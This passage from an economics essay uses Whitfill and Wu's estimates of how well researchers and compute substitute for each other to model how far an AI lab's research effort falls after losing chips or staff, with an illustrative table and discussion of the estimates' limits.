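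On that basis σ was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, reasoning that researchers need experiments close in size to the models they are trying to improve. They replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments a lab could afford. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one of these experiments rose faster than salaries, even as each calculation became cheaper. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and near-frontier experiments look like almost perfect complements.

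Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per lab per year, and the headcounts included staff who did no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant over time, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ in the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

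To see what is at stake for a damaged lab, set its researchers and research compute before the attack at 1 each and give them equal weight, which is a choice made here only for illustration. Whitfill and Wu's equation then becomes

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

| What the lab has left | Effort if substitutes (σ = 2.58) | Effort if perfect complements (σ = 0) |
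|---|---|---|
| All its researchers, a tenth of its compute | 46 percent | 10 percent |
| Half its researchers, a tenth of its compute | 27 percent | 10 percent |
| A tenth of its researchers, all its compute | 46 percent | 10 percent |

If the first estimate is right, a team with people but few chips could work at nearly half its old pace by choosing its experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. Keeping the whole team together would be well worth the money, since losing half the staff would slow the work much more. If the second is right, the team could do little until more chips arrived, and how long the setback lasted would depend almost entirely on the supply of hardware. Losing staff would make little difference until the chips arrived.

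The second result is less discouraging for a lab with modest aims. It concerns experiments close to the size of the planned model, so a team left with a tenth of its former compute could run as many of them as before if it planned a model a tenth as large. With better methods, that smaller model might be enough for the team to regain its old level. A team trying to match an undamaged rival's largest model could not scale down its plans this way.

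If chips can substitute for experienced people, a lab with plenty of chips but few such people can test many ideas that an expert would have ruled out and still find the good ones, which may be partly how xAI caught up in about two years. If chips and experienced people are complements, most of the lab's chips would be useless for research until it had hired and trained more people, and an attacker could do as much harm by driving away its staff as by destroying its data centers.

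Progress may fall by less than research effort does, because large teams duplicate some of their work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), like Whitfill and Wu's paper, allows for this by raising effort to a power below 1. If the power is one half, 46 percent of the earlier effort would give 68 percent of the earlier pace, and 10 percent would give 32 percent.

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025. Agents now do a growing share of the work, and they run on the same chips. If agents supply half of a lab's research labour, a lab that loses 90 percent of its compute also loses 45 percent of its labour. Even if labour can substitute for compute, the lab's research effort then falls to 29 percent of its former level, compared with 46 percent if all the labour were human. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026)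 treats compute for experiments, for running agents and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. A lab with few chips would have to ration them among all three.

The equation is also unreliable when a lab loses nearly all its compute. Under the first version, a lab with no compute would still have 32 percent of its old research effort, which is hard to believe in a field that depends on experiments. The data come from labs whose compute grew almost every year, so they are of little use for predicting what happens after a sudden, near-total loss.

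Whitfill and Wu counted employees without distinguishing veterans from beginners, so in their equation, a lab that replaced every experienced researcher with a new graduate would lose nothing. Their estimates can help show how much losing its chips would hold back a surviving team, but not how much of the team's value comes from what its members have learned by training earlier models.
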